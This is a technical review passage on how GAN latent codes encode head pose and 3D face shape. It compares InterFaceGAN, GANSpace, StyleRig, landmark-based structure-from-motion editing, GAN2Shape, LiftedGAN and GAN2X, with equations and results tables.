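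Pose needs less correction than most attributes. On 2,000 PGGAN faces, moving along InterFaceGAN's pose direction changed the pose score by 0.53 and no other score by more than 0.09. The eyeglasses direction changed the gender score by 0.37 and the eyeglasses score by only 0.24. SeFa's pose direction did nearly as well as InterFaceGAN's, changing pose by 0.51 and gender by −0.11, but SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses. Shen and Zhou attribute this to eyeglasses being too small a change for their method to detect.

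These scores come from a classifier with five attributes, so they could miss changes in hair, skin or lighting. When Shen and colleagues moved StyleGAN codes far along the pose direction in $z$, the skin changed colour, though this happened less in $w$.

GANSpace is worse at separating pose from other attributes. Its second component for StyleGAN2 faces combines head rotation with gender, and rotating a dog often opens its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suspect that such pairings come from the training photographs. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) also found GANSpace's edits highly entangled. They got cleaner edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently.

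Another remedy is to edit only some layers. When Härkönen and colleagues applied their second component to just the first three layers, the head turned with less change in gender and identity. Shen and colleagues measured the effect of layer choice in StyleGAN. Their pose direction changed the pose score by 0.51 when they applied it to all 18 layer inputs, by 0.42 when they applied it to the first two, and by 0.20 for the next two. From the seventh layer on, it had almost no effect. These results agree with the earlier style-mixing pictures, in which the coarsest grids also affected pose. The first two layers also accounted for much of the effect of adding eyeglasses, so they don't encode pose alone.

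### Yaw as a weighted sum

InterFaceGAN's labels throw away the size of the angle. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Linear-Encoded Facial Semantics*, kept it, and did so without human labels. They adapted the network by Wu, Rupprecht and Vedaldi that splits a face image into depth, albedo, lighting and viewpoint, and trained it on faces from StyleGAN2. Then they drew random pairs of codes and recorded how much each pair differed in $w$ and in yaw. If yaw depends linearly on the code, every pair should satisfy

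$$\Delta y \approx v^\top \Delta w$$

for the same vector $v$. Stacking the code differences into a matrix $\Delta W$ and the yaw differences into $\Delta Y$, the least-squares answer is

$$v = (\Delta W^\top \Delta W)^{-1} \Delta W^\top \Delta Y$$

which requires more pairs than there are numbers in $w$.

To check the result, they calculated $v^\top w$ for generated faces and compared it with the yaw measured by a separate landmark detector. The correlation was 0.946 for yaw and 0.765 for pitch (nodding up and down). Squaring these correlations shows that a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in $w$ accounts for about 89% of the variance in yaw and 58% of the variance in pitch. Yaw, at least, is therefore easy to decode from $w$.

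This may not fully apply to the standard StyleGAN2, because Zheng and colleagues trained their own generator with an extra penalty that pushes the numbers in $w$ to be uncorrelated and equally variable. The penalty improved image quality, and it may also have made the directions straighter. They also found some mixing of pose with light. The code direction for horizontal light had a correlation of 0.23 with yaw, and the one for vertical light had a correlation of 0.22 with pitch. They attribute this to correlations between light and viewpoint in real photographs. It could also come from the reconstruction network, which has to work out both from the same shading.

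The experiment also offers some evidence about large angles. Zheng and colleagues trained a second generator on CASIA WebFace, a photograph dataset with many more poses than FFHQ, and moved its latent codes up to ten standard deviations along the yaw direction. They added the resulting profiles to the reconstruction network's training data, and the network then estimated extreme yaw more accurately. The profiles must therefore have been geometrically plausible to some degree, although this generator's training data contained more profiles than FFHQ does.

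Zheng and colleagues also looked for directions that reshape the face. For every pixel of the depth and albedo maps, they estimated how its value changes with each number in $w$. They then broke this table of slopes into components, with a penalty that favours changes confined to a small area. On FFHQ, 43 of 200 components remained, and 28 of these affected the face or hair more than the background. One seems to raise the bridge of the nose and another to deepen the eye sockets, and others add a moustache or bags under the eyes.

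This is some of the most direct evidence from these methods that latent codes control facial relief. But each component combines depth and albedo, so the experiment doesn't show that the shape of a nose can change while its colour stays the same. The depth maps may also understate differences between individuals. Zheng and colleagues sometimes swapped the depth and albedo maps of two faces during training to keep the reconstruction network stable, reasoning that human faces are all fairly similar. This pulls every recovered shape towards the average.

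All of these methods apply one direction to every face, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge is an approximation. In their visual tool, *PolyGandr*, a user picks two groups of example faces, and the direction is the average code of one group minus the average code of the other. In their StyleGAN2 demonstration, the same direction aged both a man and a woman, but near the far end of its range the woman began to look male. They fixed this by adjusting the mix of examples used to compute the direction, without new labels or training. The procedure could presumably produce a pose direction from a few left-facing and right-facing faces, although their face demonstrations don't measure head angles. They also make a broader point, drawn from research on the curvature of latent spaces, that a direction's meaning may change farther from where it was found.

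### Tying codes to a morphable model

A step along a pose direction can turn the head further to the left, but researchers have to look at the image to see how far. *StyleRig* (Tewari, Elgharib and colleagues, 2020) lets users specify an angle by linking StyleGAN's latent codes to a morphable model. The model describes a face with 257 numbers: 80 for shape, 80 for skin, 64 for expression, 27 for lighting, and 3 each for rotation and position. The shape and skin numbers come from scans of 200 people.

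The link consists of two networks. The first takes a code $w$ and predicts the 257 parameters of the face that StyleGAN would make from it. Tewari and colleagues trained it by rendering the predicted face and comparing the rendering with StyleGAN's image, pixel by pixel and at 66 landmarks (identifiable points such as the corner of an eye). The second network, RigNet, takes a code and the desired parameters and outputs a new code.

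Training RigNet is awkward, because no picture exists of the same invented person at the desired angle. Tewari and colleagues get around this by borrowing the angle from another generated face. Suppose they want to give face A the rotation of face B. RigNet proposes a new code, and the first network reads the 257 numbers from it. They then make two comparisons:

- They take B's parameters, substitute the new code's rotation, and render the result. It should look like B, which can only happen if the new rotation equals B's.
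- They take A's parameters, substitute everything from the new code except its rotation, and render that. It should look like A, which requires that identity, expression and lighting have stayed the same.

A third loss term requires RigNet to return a code unchanged when given that code's own parameters. Training used 200,000 generated faces, with separate RigNets for pose, expression and lighting. *PIE* (2020), which extends the approach to photographs, reports that StyleRig could edit only generated faces.

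StyleRig gives finer control than moving the code along a single direction, because its change to the code depends on the face and its training explicitly discourages side effects. Tewari and colleagues found that RigNet rotated faces mostly by changing those of the 18 code vectors that feed the coarse, early layers, which agrees with the other methods.

RigNet's results are harder to use as evidence about StyleGAN, because the definition of a correct turn comes from the face scans behind the morphable model, and RigNet learned to search the latent space for codes that fit it. The most informative parts of the images may be those the morphable model doesn't cover. It has no hair, mouth interior or background, so if the hair turns plausibly with the face, that movement comes from StyleGAN.

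### Cameras and head shape from generated landmarks

*Controllable GAN Synthesis Using Non-Rigid Structure-from-Motion* (Haas, Graßhof and Brandt, 2023) aims for similar control without the scans, by building its 3D model from images generated by StyleGAN. If the generated heads had the wrong parallax as they turned, the 3D model would be wrong too, so this approach is more informative about the generator than StyleRig.

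Structure-from-motion is a family of methods for recovering an object's shape from the way points on it move between images. In the simplest version the object is rigid, and the camera is affine, meaning that it projects without perspective, as a distant camera roughly does. If $B$ lists the three coordinates of $L$ landmarks on the object, image number $i$ shows them at

$$X_i = M_i B + t_i$$

where $M_i$ is a matrix with two rows and three columns that turns and flattens the object, and $t_i$ shifts the result to its place in the picture. One can remove the shift by measuring all positions from the average landmark, both in the image and on the object. That leaves $X_i = M_i B$.

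Now stack the landmarks from $N$ images into one tall table $X$, with two rows per image (horizontal and vertical positions) and one column per landmark. It equals a tall table of cameras multiplied by $B$:

$$\underset{2N \times L}{X} = \underset{2N \times 3}{M} \; \underset{3 \times L}{B}$$

Every row of $X$ is therefore a weighted sum of the same three rows, the width, height and depth coordinates of the object, so $X$ has a rank of at most three however many images and landmarks there are. If the face were flat, the depth row would be zero or a weighted sum of the other two, and the rank would be at most two. The rank would also be at most two if the generator only squeezed and slid a flat picture.

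Ullman and Basri's theorem uses the same property: all the views are linear combinations of the same few rows. A rank of three is therefore evidence of parallax, but it doesn't show whether the generator stores a head shape or blends views with the right weights.

Haas and colleagues generated 50,000 faces and located the landmarks with standard detectors, either Dlib, which finds 68 points, or MediaPipe, which finds 468. With 68 points, $X$ has 100,000 rows and 68 columns. Its rank is much higher than three, because the faces belong to different people with different expressions, and because detectors make errors. To find the best approximation of rank three, they use the singular value decomposition, which writes any table as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

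$$X = U \Lambda V^\top, \qquad M_0 = U_0\Lambda_0, \qquad B_0 = V_0^\top$$

The subscript 0 means they keep only the three largest patterns. $M_0$ then contains a camera for each face, and $B_0$ is a rigid shape, roughly the average head.

The remainder, $X - M_0B_0$, reflects how individual faces differ from that average. Haas and colleagues describe it with 12 deformations, each written as $B_k = d_k b_k^\top$, where $d_k$ is a single direction in space and $b_k$ gives how far each landmark moves along it. Landmarks can move by positive or negative amounts, so one deformation could move the lips apart vertically. A smile that pulls the corners of the mouth outwards and upwards would need at least two deformations. Haas and colleagues use gradient descent to find the directions $d_k$ and the strength $\alpha_k$ of each deformation for each face.

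Putting the parts together, the model predicts a face's landmarks as

$$P(q) = C\,[\,I_2 \,|\, 0\,]\,R(\theta)\Big(B_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{12} \alpha_k B_k\Big) + t$$

Read from right to left, the formula deforms the average head, rotates it by three angles $\theta$, drops the depth coordinate, scales and skews the flat result with a 2×2 matrix $C$, and shifts it by $t$. The adjustable parameters $q$ consist of 20 numbers: 3 for the camera, 3 for the angles, 12 for the deformations, and 2 for the shift.

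### How much depth the factorisation recovers

There is a well-known catch in this factorisation, which Haas (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Faces and Expressions*, a doctoral thesis, sets out. For any invertible 3×3 matrix $Q$,

$$MB = (MQ)(Q^{-1}B)$$

so one can stretch or skew the shape and alter the cameras to compensate, and the landmarks stay exactly the same. A face with a long nose and a face with a short nose can therefore both fit the data. The usual solution is to require ordinary cameras, which can't skew the picture. Haas and colleagues allow $C$ to scale and skew, so they don't have this constraint.

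Their formulas take the three rows of $B_0$ from the singular value decomposition, which always makes them equally long and perpendicular. The recovered head is therefore exactly as spread out in depth as in width and height, whatever the proportions of the faces StyleGAN made. The pattern of depth in $B_0$ is correct, up to skewing, with the nose in front of the ears, but the total amount of depth is set by convention.

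This affects what a "rotation" means. Suppose the landmarks on StyleGAN's faces have half as much spread in depth as in width, so that $B_0$ exaggerates the depth by a factor of two. The model then represents a true 20-degree turn as a 10.3-degree turn plus a 4.5% narrowing, which $C$ supplies. If an editor changes only the angle and leaves $C$ alone, the target face will be about 5% wider than a rigid turn would give. Haas and colleagues describe their rotation edits as changes to $\theta$. An edited face can closely match such a target without having turned quite as a solid head would.

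### From a change of pose to a change of code

To connect these 20 numbers to StyleGAN, Haas and colleagues train a small network $\phi$, with three hidden layers of 512 units, to predict $q$ from the code $w$ alone. During training, they compare the landmarks computed from the prediction, $P(\phi(w))$, with those the detector finds in the generated image. They leave the generator unchanged.

To edit a face with code $w_0$ and parameters $q_0$, they need to run $\phi$ backwards. Close to $w_0$ one can approximate it by a straight line:

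$$\phi(w) \approx \phi(w_0) + J(w - w_0)$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of $\phi$ at $w_0$, a table of slopes with 20 rows and 512 columns for codes in W. Each entry says how quickly one parameter changes when one number in the code changes. Solving for the code gives

$$w = w_0 + J^{+}(q - q_0)$$

The code has far more numbers than $q$, so many different changes to the code would have the desired effect. The pseudo-inverse $J^{+}$ gives the smallest of them.

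A toy case shows how this works. Let the code have two numbers and let yaw be the only parameter, with $J = (2, 1)$, so that yaw rises by 2 for each unit of the first number and by 1 for each unit of the second. To raise yaw by 1, one could change the first number by 0.5, or the second by 1. The pseudo-inverse spreads the change in proportion to the slopes:

$$J^{+} = \frac{J^\top}{JJ^\top} = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

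This change gives $2 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.2 = 1$, and its length is 0.447, shorter than 0.5 or 1.

With more parameters, the method can also change one while holding the others fixed. Suppose the second number in the code affects smiling, so that $J$ gains a second row, $(0, 1)$. Raising yaw by 1 without changing the smile then means keeping the second number fixed, so the answer becomes $(0.5, 0)$. InterFaceGAN's projection would give the same direction here, but $J$ changes from face to face, so this method adapts the edit to the starting face.

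"Smallest" refers to distance in latent space, though, and a small distance doesn't guarantee that hair or identity stays the same. Neither is among the 20 parameters. In practice, Haas and colleagues found that this linear edit mostly changed the intended property but didn't preserve identity well. They therefore offer a slower alternative, which searches for the code by gradient descent:

$$\min_w \; \|\phi(w) - q_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \lambda\, D(G(w), G(w_0))$$

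$D$ measures how different the new image is from the old one. If $D$ is ArcFace, a face-recognition network, the penalty rises when the edited face looks like someone else. The path through latent space can now bend, and in the example pictures the person remains more recognisable. Using ArcFace has a small drawback for a study of geometry, because the appearance of the turned head then depends partly on a network outside the generator.

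### Results for StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3

In their main test, Haas and colleagues sampled 1,000 latent codes, edited them by the gradient method with the ArcFace penalty, and ran the Dlib detector on the edited images. Both generators were trained on the aligned FFHQ photographs. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Generator and space | Error in predicted landmarks, before editing | The same, after editing | Distance of edited face's landmarks from the target | Identity loss |
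|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, Z | 0.037 | 0.094 | 0.123 | 0.190 |
| StyleGAN2, W | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.057 | 0.331 |
| StyleGAN2, W+ | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.181 | 0.019 |
| StyleGAN3, Z | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.264 |
| StyleGAN3, W | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.296 |
| StyleGAN3, W+ | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.160 | 0.034 |

In the first column, which covers decoding, a small network predicts the positions of the landmarks from $w$ alone several times more accurately than from $z$. Like any decoding from the latent code, this is weak evidence on its own.

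The distance from the target is more interesting because it compares the requested landmarks with a new measurement on the edited image. In W, the distance was 0.057 for StyleGAN2 and 0.045 for StyleGAN3. How good these results are depends on how far the landmarks had to move, so without the same distance for unedited faces, the figures are most useful for comparing the latent spaces.

W+ scores very well on identity but poorly on every measure that involves moving the face. Its edited faces were about three times as far from the target as those in W. Its identity scores are probably high because many of the edits barely changed the picture, and a face that hasn't moved is easy to recognise. Identity scores are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how much the head turned.

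Prediction error also increased after editing, by a factor of about four for StyleGAN2 in W and nearly three for StyleGAN3. The gradient method searches for codes at which $\phi$ outputs the desired value, but $\phi$ is sometimes wrong at the codes it finds, so the detector's measurement is needed to check the result.

The remaining comparisons use example pictures. Haas and colleagues judge their yaw edits to be about as good as those of InterFaceGAN and GANSpace, and their smile edits arguably better. They transfer pose and expression from one generated face to another by copying $q$. They also edit photographs after GAN inversion, and could use the same $\phi$ even when the inversion method had adjusted the generator's weights.

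### Why shifting and tilting need unaligned photographs

The model has parameters for shifting the face and for roll (tilting the head towards a shoulder), but they are of little use with an ordinary FFHQ generator. The training photographs are aligned, so the discriminator was never shown a real portrait with the face off-centre or tilted, and training did not reward the generator for making one. Härkönen and colleagues found no component that shifts the face, and Zheng and colleagues left roll and position out of their tests for the same reason.

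The Jacobian's rows for roll and shift are close to zero. If the toy example had $J = (0.002, 0.001)$, the smallest change of code that raises the parameter by 1 would be $(400, 200)$, which would move the code far from any code used in training. Haas and colleagues were able to tilt and shift faces by changing $w$ in a StyleGAN3 trained on FFHQU, an unaligned version of the same photographs.

StyleGAN3 also has a built-in way to shift and rotate images, through the wave patterns at its input. Haas and colleagues compared this with editing $w$ and found that shifts looked much the same. But the built-in rotation turned the picture about a point in the middle of its left edge, which moved the whole face upwards, while the edit through $w$ turned the face about its own centre.

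A graphics program with a 3D model of a head can roll it as easily as turn it sideways, but StyleGAN can only move a head in the ways that head poses varied in its training photographs. This is evidence against the idea that these edits draw on a general ability to rotate solid objects. It doesn't rule out an internal representation of the head's shape, since a generator could have one and still use it only at familiar angles.

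### Between the landmarks

The results for W support the claim that researchers can predict the pose and the positions of several dozen facial points from the code, and can change the code to move these points most of the way to a chosen place. The points also fit a model in which a single head, with a fixed set of deformations, turns in front of a camera.

However, Haas and colleagues assumed that model in advance. The singular value decomposition returns three leading patterns for any table of numbers, and they chose to treat these as width, height and depth. The table covered 50,000 different people, so variation in the width or length of faces could supply some of the third pattern, even if the generator only distorted flat pictures. A stronger test would apply the factorisation to many views of one generated person and check whether three patterns account for nearly all the movement.

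The other limitation is that the landmarks cover only parts of the face. Dlib's 68 points trace the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, with none on the cheeks or forehead. The jaw points are also unreliable for this purpose, because detectors tend to put them on the visible outline of the face, which falls on different skin after the head turns. MediaPipe's 468 points include the cheeks and forehead, but smooth skin has few marks to locate, so the detector probably places many of these points based on where they usually are on a face.

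Haas and colleagues describe their method as giving an "implicit dense 3D reconstruction" because it lets one view the complete face from a new angle. The density comes from StyleGAN, which fills in every pixel, while they measure only the 68 landmarks. Someone with hollow cheeks and someone with full cheeks could have the same landmarks and so the same $q$. Testing whether the shading on those cheeks changes correctly as the head turns requires a method that recovers a depth for every pixel.

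## Recovering a 3D shape from the images a generator can make

Pan and colleagues built GAN2Shape to test whether GANs trained on 2D images capture shape. The method recovers a depth for every pixel of a face. If StyleGAN2 can generate images of one invented person from many angles and under varied lighting, an algorithm can work out the shape of the face from them, much as it could from photographs of a real person. Getting these images is difficult because the latent codes are not labelled by viewpoint or lighting. GAN2Shape therefore makes a rough estimate of how the turned face would look, and the generator corrects it.

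### From an ellipsoid to a face

A renderer combines the face's depth map $d$, albedo image $a$, viewpoint $v$ (three angles and three shifts) and light direction $l$ into a picture:

$$\hat{I} = \Pi\big(\Lambda(a, d, l),\, d,\, v\big)$$

The inner function, $\Lambda$, lights the face. It computes the normals $n$ from the depth map and gives each pixel $p$ the colour

$$J_p = \big(k_s + k_d \max(0,\, n_p \cdot l)\big)\, a_p$$

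where $k_s$ is the strength of the ambient light, which reaches every surface equally, and $k_d$ the strength of the light from direction $l$. The outer function, $\Pi$, turns the lit face. It places each pixel in space at its depth, rotates and shifts the resulting points, and projects them onto a new picture. A pixel at $p$ moves to

$$p' \propto K\,(d_p\, R\, K^{-1} p + T)$$

where $K$ describes the camera, $R$ is the rotation and $T$ the shift. Pan and colleagues took this renderer from Unsup3d, the network with which Wu and colleagues recovered face shapes from single photographs by assuming symmetry. It contains no information about faces in particular. It is also differentiable, so an algorithm can calculate how to change the depth map to make the rendered picture more accurate.

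One picture is not enough to determine the depth. A flat card with the portrait printed on it reproduces the portrait perfectly. GAN2Shape gets the other pictures it needs in three steps:

1. It starts with an ellipsoid placed over the face, seen from the front and lit from the front. A network adjusts the albedo until the rendering matches the generated portrait. The result is a face painted on an egg.
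2. It renders the painted egg from random angles and under random lights. These renderings have distorted features and odd shadows, but they show roughly how a face changes when it turns. An encoder then looks for latent codes whose images resemble the renderings. Because the generator has learned to make realistic faces, its versions tend to keep the turn and the lighting and lose the distortions.
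3. It fits one depth map and one albedo image to all the generator's versions together, while two further networks estimate the viewpoint and light of each version separately. It does not reuse the angles at which it rendered the egg, because the generator's face may have turned by a different amount.

The fitted depth map then replaces the ellipsoid, and the steps repeat. The default is four cycles in total, and the later ones add details such as wrinkles.

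The face from the earlier calculation, with its eyes at $x=\pm 3$ and its nose 3 units in front of them, shows how the correction works. Suppose the egg puts the nose only 2 units in front. After a 20-degree turn, the painted nose is at 0.68. If the nose is at 1.03 in the generator's version, the algorithm has to increase the depth to 3. But the algorithm also has to estimate the angle from the same pictures. A turn of 15 degrees with a nose 4 units long would put the nose in almost the same place, and the eyes at ±2.90 instead of ±2.82. The estimate of the total relief therefore depends on a difference in width of less than 3%, along with whatever the shading adds. The problem is milder than it was with landmarks, where stretching the depth changed nothing.

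### Keeping the latent offsets valid

The generated portrait has a known code $w$, so the encoder $E$ only has to predict an offset to add to it. At first, Pan and colleagues merely penalised large offsets. The encoder could then still find codes unlike any that the mapping network produces, and at such codes the generator may reproduce the egg's distortions instead of removing them. They therefore restricted the offset for each rendering $I_i$ to

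$$\Delta w_i = F(E(I_i)) - F(0)$$

where $F$ is the mapping network and 0 is the centre of the bell curve from which $z$ comes. Every offset is now the difference between two codes that the mapping network can produce. The sum $w + \Delta w_i$ may still be a code that it can't produce, but in practice the restriction helps. On the synthetic faces described below, it reduced the depth error from 0.925 to 0.756. For more varied pictures, including photographs of celebrities and cars, the full restriction was sometimes too strong, and Pan and colleagues sent the encoder's output through only the last two of the mapping network's eight layers.

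The method therefore works only if the generator can't perfectly reproduce an egg-shaped face. If it could, its images would fit the ellipsoid, and the depth map would never improve.

### Accuracy on faces with known shape

Pan and colleagues measured accuracy on synthetic faces whose true depth is known, generated with the Basel Face Model, a morphable model. They trained a StyleGAN2 on 160,000 pictures of these faces instead of using the usual one trained on FFHQ. They ran eight cycles on 200 training pictures together. For each of 500 test pictures, they found a latent code by GAN inversion and then ran one cycle.

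The depth error, which they adopted from Wu and colleagues, compares the recovered depth $d$ with the true depth $d^*$ at every pixel:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\overline{\Delta^2} - \big(\overline{\Delta}\big)^2}, \qquad \Delta = \log d - \log d^*$$

The bars stand for averages over the picture, so this is the standard deviation of $\Delta$. Multiplying every recovered distance by the same factor does not change the error. Wu and colleagues assume a camera about one metre away, where an error of 0.756 × 0.01 corresponds to nearly 8 millimetres. The researchers also report the average angle between the recovered and true normals.

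| Method | Assumes symmetry | Depth error (× 0.01) | Error in normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the true depth | No | 0.419 | 10.8° |
| GAN2Shape | Yes | 0.756 | 14.8° |
| Unsup3d | Yes | 0.807 | 16.3° |
| GAN2Shape without the offset restriction | Yes | 0.925 | 16.4° |
| GAN2Shape | No | 1.023 | 17.1° |
| Unsup3d | No | 1.334 | 33.8° |
| Average of all the true depth maps | – | 1.978 | 23.0° |
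| Flat surface | – | 2.723 | 43.2° |

When both methods assume symmetry, GAN2Shape's depth error is only 6% lower than Unsup3d's, so Unsup3d is nearly as accurate with mirror images as GAN2Shape is with generated views. Without the assumption, the difference is much larger, especially for the normals. Unsup3d's normals become worse than those of the average depth map, while GAN2Shape's are only about two degrees worse than with symmetry. This is the best evidence in the table that the generator's images help.

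Both methods easily beat the average depth map, and Wu and colleagues take this to show that their network recovers the individual's shape. But the synthetic heads face in different directions, and the average blends them pixel by pixel. An average head turned to the correct pose would probably score better than 1.978, even though it contains no information about the individual. Neither team reports that comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from getting the pose right.

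### What the ellipsoid, the renderer and symmetry contribute

The ellipsoid, the renderer and the symmetry assumption could together supply most of the geometry, but several experiments indicate roughly how much each contributes.

The starting ellipsoid has little influence on the final shape. When Pan and colleagues halved its height, the depth error went from 0.756 to 0.764. Starting from a solid that was half ellipsoid and half sphere gave 0.769, and shifting the ellipsoid sideways by a quarter of the picture's width gave 0.775. If the final shape were mainly left over from the starting shape, these changes should have raised the error much more.

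Starting from a flat surface raised the error to 1.021. A flat surface shows no parallax when it rotates and has the same shading everywhere, so its renderings give the encoder little information. The ellipsoid therefore seems to matter mainly because it gets the generator to produce different views.

However, these runs all assumed symmetry and trained on 200 faces together before moving on to single ones, which can correct a bad starting shape. When Pan and colleagues fitted single faces without the joint training, the method still recovered from a lopsided or slightly shifted ellipsoid, but starting from a flat surface or a large shift gave visibly worse results.

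The renderer alone can't determine the right surface. Galatolo and Nilsson (2022) showed this in a replication, *[Re] Replicating and Improving GAN2Shape Through Novel Shape Priors and Training Steps*, by running the method on a picture of a car with no starting shape. The method reproduced the picture very well, but from an extremely noisy depth map.

The symmetry assumption supplies part of the geometry. Without it, GAN2Shape's depth error is 35% higher. Unsup3d depends on it even more. When Wu and colleagues stopped requiring the albedo to be symmetric, their network's error rose from 0.793 to 2.916, higher than the error for a flat surface. Shading matters too. The error rose to 2.406 when the network predicted a shading map directly instead of calculating it from the depth and the light.

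Even the runs without symmetry use some outside information. GAN2Shape draws its random viewpoints from a bell curve, and for faces Pan and colleagues set the curve's mean and spread with Unsup3d's viewpoint network. The exact values probably don't matter much, because Pan and colleagues used statistics from FFHQ portraits for cars and churches and found that this worked well. The comparison with Unsup3d is also uneven, because only GAN2Shape starts from an ellipsoid.

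Pan and colleagues tested the generator's contribution more cleanly by keeping the method fixed and training the generator, StyleGAN2, on fewer pictures to make it worse. With 3,000 pictures instead of 160,000, the depth error rose only from 0.756 to 0.794. With 1,000 it rose to 0.945, which they attribute to the generator's poorer images. The ellipsoid, renderer and symmetry assumption were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the generator. An even better control would be the ellipsoid's error before any fitting, or after fitting to images from a generator known to have learned only flat distortions, but Pan and colleagues report neither.

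### Horses, hidden surfaces and unstable runs

GAN2Shape gets the rough shape of a horse's head and belly, but the rest can be badly wrong. An ellipsoid has no legs or neck, so turning it gives a poor idea of how a horse looks from another side. The method also recovers no back surface for any object, because its output is a depth map. The survey *3D GANs and Latent Space* (2023) gives both limitations as reasons for building generators with an explicit 3D representation. But these are limitations of the method, and the generator may well be able to show the horse from other sides.

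The replication had mixed results. Galatolo and Nilsson partly rewrote the code and tested it on some of the cars, cat faces and celebrity portraits that Pan and colleagues had used. They judged the shapes by eye because these pictures have no true depth data to check them against. Most frontal human faces came out well, apart from some missing chins and foreheads. Cats' noses were often level with the rest of the face. The method gave a human face seen from the side the relief of a face seen from the front, which suggests that the starting shape, or an average face, influenced the result more than the picture did.

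Identical runs sometimes gave different shapes. Galatolo and Nilsson suspect that the 8 to 16 random views they used at each step were too few. They also speculate that the first few steps fix where the peaks and valleys of the depth map lie, and that later steps change only their size. Replacing the ellipsoid with a smoothed block with the object's outline improved noses on both cats and people.

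The recovered shape depended more on the starting shape in the replication than in the benchmark, probably partly because Galatolo and Nilsson fitted one picture at a time, without the joint training on 200 faces. Pan and colleagues' own single-face runs were also more sensitive to the starting shape. The benchmark figures are for the more stable version of the method, tested on hairless synthetic heads.

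### One 3D generator for all faces

GAN2Shape has to solve each picture separately, which took Galatolo and Nilsson about an hour and a half per face. Shi, Aggarwal and Jain (2020), in *Lifting 2D StyleGAN for 3D-Aware Face Generation*, instead trained a single system, LiftedGAN, that works for every latent code. One network changes the code so that StyleGAN2 generates the same person from the front in neutral light. Other networks predict a depth map from the new code, and predict the original pose and light from the old one. A renderer similar to GAN2Shape's then reconstructs the face.

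Training compares the result with StyleGAN2's original image and with a version that uses mirrored albedo and depth. LiftedGAN also renders each face from a random new viewpoint and changes the latent code to match. StyleGAN2 generates an image from the changed code, which should agree with the rendering. When Shi and colleagues trained everything on this comparison directly, the faces became flat. StyleGAN2 often turned the head less than they had asked, and flattening the face was the easiest way to account for the missing parallax. Like Pan and colleagues, they solved this by estimating how far the generated head had actually turned, then fitting the depth.

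The researchers tested LiftedGAN's shapes by comparing its depth maps for 1,000 generated faces with those from an established face-reconstruction network. Generated faces have no true depth, so the test measures only how closely the two networks agree. Its scale also differs from the one used for GAN2Shape. The error was 0.435 for LiftedGAN and 0.472 for an Unsup3d trained on StyleGAN2's images. LiftedGAN's error rose to 0.548 when it was trained without the comparison from new viewpoints, and to 0.623 when it was trained without the mirrored version.

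Symmetry thus mattered more than the generated views. Without it, LiftedGAN could no longer produce a reasonable shape, but Shi and colleagues note that the model could still turn the face to some extent. A model can therefore produce a plausible turn without a good depth map.

Yılmaz, Kınlı and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Lifting 2D StyleGAN for 3D-Aware Face Generation*, retrained LiftedGAN and confirmed that it rotates and relights faces. They could not reproduce the depth comparison because the code for it wasn't public. In their rerun, the version without symmetry produced the most realistic pictures, with an FID of 15.50 against 25.54 for the full system, but its shapes were implausible. (FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and lower is better.) Realistic pictures are therefore a poor guide to whether the shape is right, even in a system with an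 explicit depth map.

In LiftedGAN, the ability to extend to new angles and lighting came from the renderer rather than from StyleGAN2. Changing StyleGAN2's latent code failed to turn heads to large angles, which are rare in the training photographs. Rendering the recovered depth map from those angles worked much better. StyleGAN2 also had trouble with lighting that Shi and colleagues chose by hand, so during training they borrowed lighting from other generated faces.

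Besides the latent code, the depth network receives StyleGAN2's last feature map, which Shi and colleagues added because it helped to recover facial details. That feature map is one step away from the finished picture, so part of the depth may come from ordinary depth estimation on an image rather than from the latent code.

None of these experiments recovered a good shape from the generator's images without assuming either a solid starting shape or symmetry. GAN2Shape succeeded without symmetry when it started from the ellipsoid, and partly succeeded from a flat surface when it assumed symmetry. LiftedGAN, which doesn't use an ellipsoid, failed without symmetry. The car that came out as noise had no starting shape, and Pan and colleagues' settings for cars don't assume symmetry. The assumptions may not supply the whole answer, though. Working out shape, pose and light together is a hard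 search with many wrong solutions, and such a search may need a good starting point even when the images determine the result.

### Shiny skin and a better surface

Tewari, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GAN2X*, kept the cycle of crude renderings and corrected images but replaced the depth map. One network takes any point in space and outputs its distance from the surface, so the face is the set of points where the distance is zero. Another network gives the albedo at each point and how shiny it is. The colour of a pixel, before a final brightness correction, is

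$$C = k_a A + k_d\big(\max(0, n \cdot l)\, A + K_s \max(0, n \cdot h)^P\big)$$

The term with $A$, the albedo, is the same matt shading as before, with $k_a$ for the ambient light. The new term is the highlight, which is brightest where the normal $n$ points along $h$, the direction halfway between the light and the camera. $K_s$ sets the highlight's strength, and a larger $P$ makes it smaller and sharper. When only the camera moves, the highlight slides across the surface but the matt shading does not change.

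The fitted faces had shinier lips than skin, and the fitted cats had shinier eyes than fur. StyleGAN2's images therefore contain highlights that move roughly as real ones would, unlike a fixed white mark painted on the lips. But the method wrongly gave car tyres a high shininess $P$, because their highlights were too weak to estimate it from.

GAN2X was also the most accurate method in its own paper's tests on real people with 3D scans. The tests measured accuracy by Chamfer distance, which is based on the distance from points on one surface to the nearest points on the other.

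| Method | Chamfer distance, real scans | Error in normals, generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Unsup3d | 3.60 | 18.66° |
| GAN2Shape | 2.62 | 21.75° |
| GAN2X | 2.08 | 12.67° |

GAN2Shape beat Unsup3d by a much larger margin on the scans than on the synthetic faces, but it did worse than Unsup3d on the normals. The normals test used 500 generated faces and took its reference normals from a network trained on studio measurements, so it is less reliable than a comparison with scans. Still, it suggests that GAN2Shape's advantage depends on what is measured.

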